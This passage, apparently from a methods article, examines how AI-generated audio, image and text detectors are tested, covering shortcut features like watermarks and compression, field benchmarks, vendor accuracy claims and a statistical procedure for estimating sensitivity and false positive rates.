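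Müller and Debus then tested a commercial detector through its public interface, using 100 genuine English recordings. It classified 4% of them as fake, and 13% after they added the PerTh watermark. The vendor confirmed that the detector's training data included a lot of speech with this watermark. The detector still caught nearly all the fakes, with or without a watermark. The German research ministry supported the study, and Müller is also affiliated with Resemble AI, the company behind PerTh.

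This problem is likely to become more common now that the EU requires providers to mark their output. A test set built from recent AI files and older human-made ones will often have watermarks only in the AI files.

Image collections have a similar problem with compression. In GenImage, a widely used collection, the photographs are JPEG files and the generated images are uncompressed, and detectors trained on it partly learned to recognise JPEG files. *Fake or JPEG?* (2024) reports that these detectors were more likely to call a generated image real after it was compressed. Compression could have caused this by destroying traces of AI, but the detectors also became better at recognising real photographs of faces, which have no such traces, as the researchers compressed the photographs more heavily.

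Text detectors can rely on similar shortcuts. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) concludes that many depend on stylistic features of a particular dataset instead of stable signs of AI writing.

### Field tests on images

Detectors usually do much worse on images from real posts than on images that researchers generated or took from AI art communities. For *WildAIGC-Bench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 600 AI-generated or edited images that had circulated online, along with 638 credited photographs of similar subjects. They used language models to search news and fact-checking sites for candidates. People then checked the evidence for each image, such as the maker's disclosure, the original photograph or a published investigation. They didn't use any AI-image detector to choose the images.

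Yu and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, for which guessing gives 50%. All ten specialised image detectors did worse in this test than their average across eight earlier collections. PE-518, which had the best average on those collections, dropped from 95% to 61%. The team had built PE-518 for comparison and trained it partly on WildRF, one of the eight collections, where it scored 99%.

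General-purpose models such as Gemini and GPT averaged 73%, compared with 58% for the specialised detectors. Part of their advantage came from reading labels. Some of the AI images were screenshots of posts, and when the team cropped the surrounding text out of 126 of these and tested them again, GPT-5.6's sensitivity dropped from 62% to 34%. It had flagged a picture of a train as AI-generated because of a visible watermark from Sora, OpenAI's video generator, but accepted the same picture as real once the watermark was gone. A test on uncropped posts therefore partly measures whether a model can read a disclosure.

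Small edits were hardest to detect. The team had 20 edited images paired with their original photographs, and in 17 pairs most of the systems classified both versions as real.

The table compares this test with two others. Hive is a commercial detector, and B-Free is an openly available one from 2025.

| Test | AI images | Detector | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 600 documented fakes and edits | B-Free | 36% | 3% |
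| Yu and colleagues | The same | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 60% | 2% |
| Chrysidis and colleagues | 10,866 images with Community Notes | B-Free | 53% | 28% |
| Chrysidis and colleagues | The same | GPT-5-mini | 55% | 15% |
| Ali | 200 images posted on X in April 2026 | Hive | 84% | 0% |

B-Free wrongly flagged 28% of real images in one test and 3% in the other. The news photographs that Yu and colleagues used have known photographers or archives, while the miscaptioned pictures on X had probably been copied and edited more, and some may be mislabeled. A researcher correcting a prevalence estimate for X could get very different answers depending on which false positive rate they used.

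Sensitivity also depends on the age of the images. In the X data, the detector RINE caught 75% of AI images from early 2023 but only 39% of those from late 2025, while false positive rates stayed roughly stable.

The Hive result comes from Ali (2026), *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection*. Ali works at the Alan Turing Institute. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, funded the research. The AI images came from posts on X in the week after OpenAI released its GPT-Image-2 model, and the photographs came from Flickr uploads between 2004 and early 2014. Hive flagged none of the 200 photographs, but old Flickr pictures are weak evidence of how it would treat a photo taken on a current phone and posted on X. The origin of the AI images is also less certain than in a laboratory test, because X strips the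 C2PA metadata that could have confirmed it.

### Field tests on text

*Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (2026) tests eight detectors on single social media posts, first on held-out posts from its own dataset and then on Fox8-23, a collection of real posts that none of the detectors had trained on. The paper measures AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random AI post higher than a random human one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The best detector scored 0.964 on the held-out posts and 0.722 on Fox8-23. Binoculars dropped from 0.665 to 0.550, which is close to guessing.

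Even without labelled posts, researchers can sometimes tell that a laboratory test has misled them. *SnapJudge* (2026) describes a detector for scientific papers that distinguished human, AI-polished and AI-generated passages well on the team's own test texts. On real arXiv papers, it classified up to 31.1% of passages in a month as AI-generated but at most 1.1% as AI-polished. The low share of polished text is hard to believe, because most authors who disclose AI use at the conference ICLR say they used it for editing. The team concluded that its artificially polished texts differ from real polished texts. Its public demo now counts polished text as human.

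A detector that misses AI text can also make AI content seem absent. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Reddit posts and comments from 2024–25 had almost the same detector scores as those from 2021–22. But the detector couldn't reliably recognise AI-written comments when the researchers tested it on text they had generated with four models. The flat scores are therefore no evidence that people weren't posting AI comments.

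### Who tests the commercial detectors

Detector companies report near-perfect figures for their own tools. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) lists several, including 99.98% accuracy on AI text for Pangram, and 99.76% average accuracy with a 0.08% false positive rate for GPTZero.

Independent tests on laboratory text partly support these claims. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025), by two University of Chicago researchers, tested three commercial detectors and one open-source detector on text such as news, reviews and CVs. According to The Decoder, Pangram made almost no errors on medium and long passages. GPTZero and Originality.ai wrongly flagged at most 1% of longer human texts but did poorly on very short ones. The open-source detector did far worse. The university's summary of the paper, also titled *Artificial Writing and Automated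 Detection* (BFI, 2025), gives false positive rates of up to 78% for open-source tools.

The Epoch AI test of author imitations described earlier also used 495 human passages by 99 authors. The Decoder reports that Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them and Originality.ai flagged 19, or 3.8%.

These tests measured sensitivity on text that the researchers had generated themselves, which may not resemble what people publish. Prices and query limits also keep independent tests small. Dycke and colleagues ran GPTZero and Pangram only on their own recorded texts, because running them on all six of their collections would have cost over $1,500. Ali tested Hive on only 400 images because it limits users to 100 queries a day.

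Some testers, like two of the newspaper audit's co-authors, have a stake in the results. Most of the *WildAIGC-Bench* team works for the Chinese technology company Ant Group, and some of them helped develop Veritas++, one of the detectors tested. Veritas++ came second of six in its category, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism.

### Can an imperfect test still rank detectors?

A researcher who only wants to choose the better of two detectors may not need their exact error rates. If both are tested against the same flawed labels, the better one might still score higher.

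This is true under one condition, which is that the disclosed posts are a random selection of the AI posts. Let *u* be the AI share of the unlabelled posts. Counting those posts as human gives

apparent false positive rate = (1 − *u*) × true false positive rate + *u* × sensitivity,

and therefore

sensitivity − apparent false positive rate = (1 − *u*) × (sensitivity − true false positive rate).

In the example, the left side is 0.80 − 0.15 = 0.65, and the right side is 5/6 × 0.78 = 0.65. Since *u* is the same for every detector tested on the same posts, the detector with the largest apparent gap also has the largest true gap. For the same reason, incomplete labels don't change rankings by balanced accuracy or AUC, but they can change a ranking by false positive rate alone, as in the case of the perfect detector.

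When disclosure isn't random, the ranking of two detectors can reverse. Suppose detector A catches 95% of disclosed AI posts and 76% of undisclosed ones, while detector B catches 88% of both. If their false positive rates are equal, B is better, because it catches 88% of all AI posts compared with A's 80%. But A ranks first both in the test on disclosed posts and in the comparison of apparent gaps.

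Published tests suggest that a flaw affecting all detectors similarly often leaves their ranking unchanged. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) corrected for GenImage's compression problem, which changed its conclusions about compression but not the ranking of the detectors. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) ranks seven text detectors, with Pangram first and GPTZero second, and controlling for length didn't change the order.

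Detector rankings are less reliable when the detectors are tested on a different kind of content. PE-518 had the best average of the ten image detectors on the earlier collections but came fourth on *WildAIGC-Bench*. Among the social media text detectors, the top two kept their places on Fox8-23, but OSM-Det rose from last to third. Dycke and colleagues found no consistent winner among eight open detectors on six collections, and suspect that some detectors did well on collections that overlapped with their training data.

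Ranking detectors on flawed labels gives reasonable evidence of which is better when the gap between them is large and the order is the same across several kinds of label. But the ranking doesn't provide the sensitivity needed to estimate prevalence.

### A testing procedure

1. Before running the detector, write down its version, the threshold, what counts as AI-generated and how to treat "mixed" verdicts. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, GPTZero's false positive rate on individual essays from before ChatGPT was about ten times higher when the researchers also counted mixed and less confident verdicts. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia recommend fixing an acceptable false positive rate in advance, reporting sensitivity at that rate, and naming the population used to set it.
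2. Build the positives and negatives separately, from sources that are reliable for each, such as recorded AI drafting for positives and archived old posts for negatives. The negatives should include the human writing most likely to cause false alarms. *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* notes that GPTZero makes the most false alarms on short documents, and that earlier detectors flagged essays by non-native English writers far more often than those by native writers.
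3. Remove features that give the answer away. Give both groups the same file format and compression, crop out captions and visible AI labels, and put watermarks in both groups or neither. *Where Detectors Fail* (2026) applies the same JPEG compression to every generated image for this reason.
4. Check whether the detector's developers trained it on any of the test items. If they won't say, use items that are newer than the detector.
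5. Report sensitivity separately for each source of labels and each period, and never merge disclosed posts, platform-labelled posts and researchers' own texts into one figure.
6. Have people review a random sample of the unlabelled posts that the detector flagged, and another of those it didn't flag, without seeing its verdicts.
7. Give a confidence interval for every rate.

The review in step 6 can estimate the true error rates. In the version of the example where disclosed posts are easier to detect, the detector flags 1,380 of the 9,600 unlabelled posts. Suppose reviewers examine 200 of the flagged posts and find that 177 are AI-generated, then examine 400 of the 8,220 unflagged posts and find that 18 are. Scaling up these samples gives about 1,221 AI-generated posts that the detector caught and 370 that it missed. Adding the 380 disclosed posts it caught and the 20 it missed gives a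 sensitivity of 1,601 / 1,991, or 80%. The estimated false positive rate is 2%.

Reviewing only the flagged posts would give the detector's precision but not its sensitivity, because all the AI posts it missed are unflagged. The unflagged posts are also the main source of uncertainty in the sensitivity estimate. The sample of 400 unflagged posts contained only 18 AI posts, so the 95% interval for sensitivity runs from about 73% to 86%. Extra reviewing time is therefore best used on unflagged posts.

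Reviewers' mistakes can push the estimated sensitivity up or down. If reviewers wrongly called 5% of human posts AI-generated, the estimate would drop to about 67%. If they recognised only half of the AI posts that the detector missed, the estimate would rise to about 89%. Reviewers should therefore look for outside evidence, as Yu and colleagues did, and record "unclear" when they find none.

A result of zero errors also needs an interval, as with the old papers that NeurIPS checked. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports a false positive rate of zero for Pangram and GPTZero after neither flagged any of 200 human texts. By Ali's calculation for a sample of that size, the true rate could be as high as 1.83%, which would mean 146 false alarms among the 8,000 human posts in the example. Showing that a rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,700 human texts without an error.

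Those texts should also come from many different people. Epoch AI's 495 passages produced no false alarms, which puts the upper limit on the false-alarm rate at about 0.7% if the passages are independent. But each author supplied five passages. If those five were so alike that the detector always treated them the same way, the test would effectively have only 99 passages, and the limit would be 3.7%.
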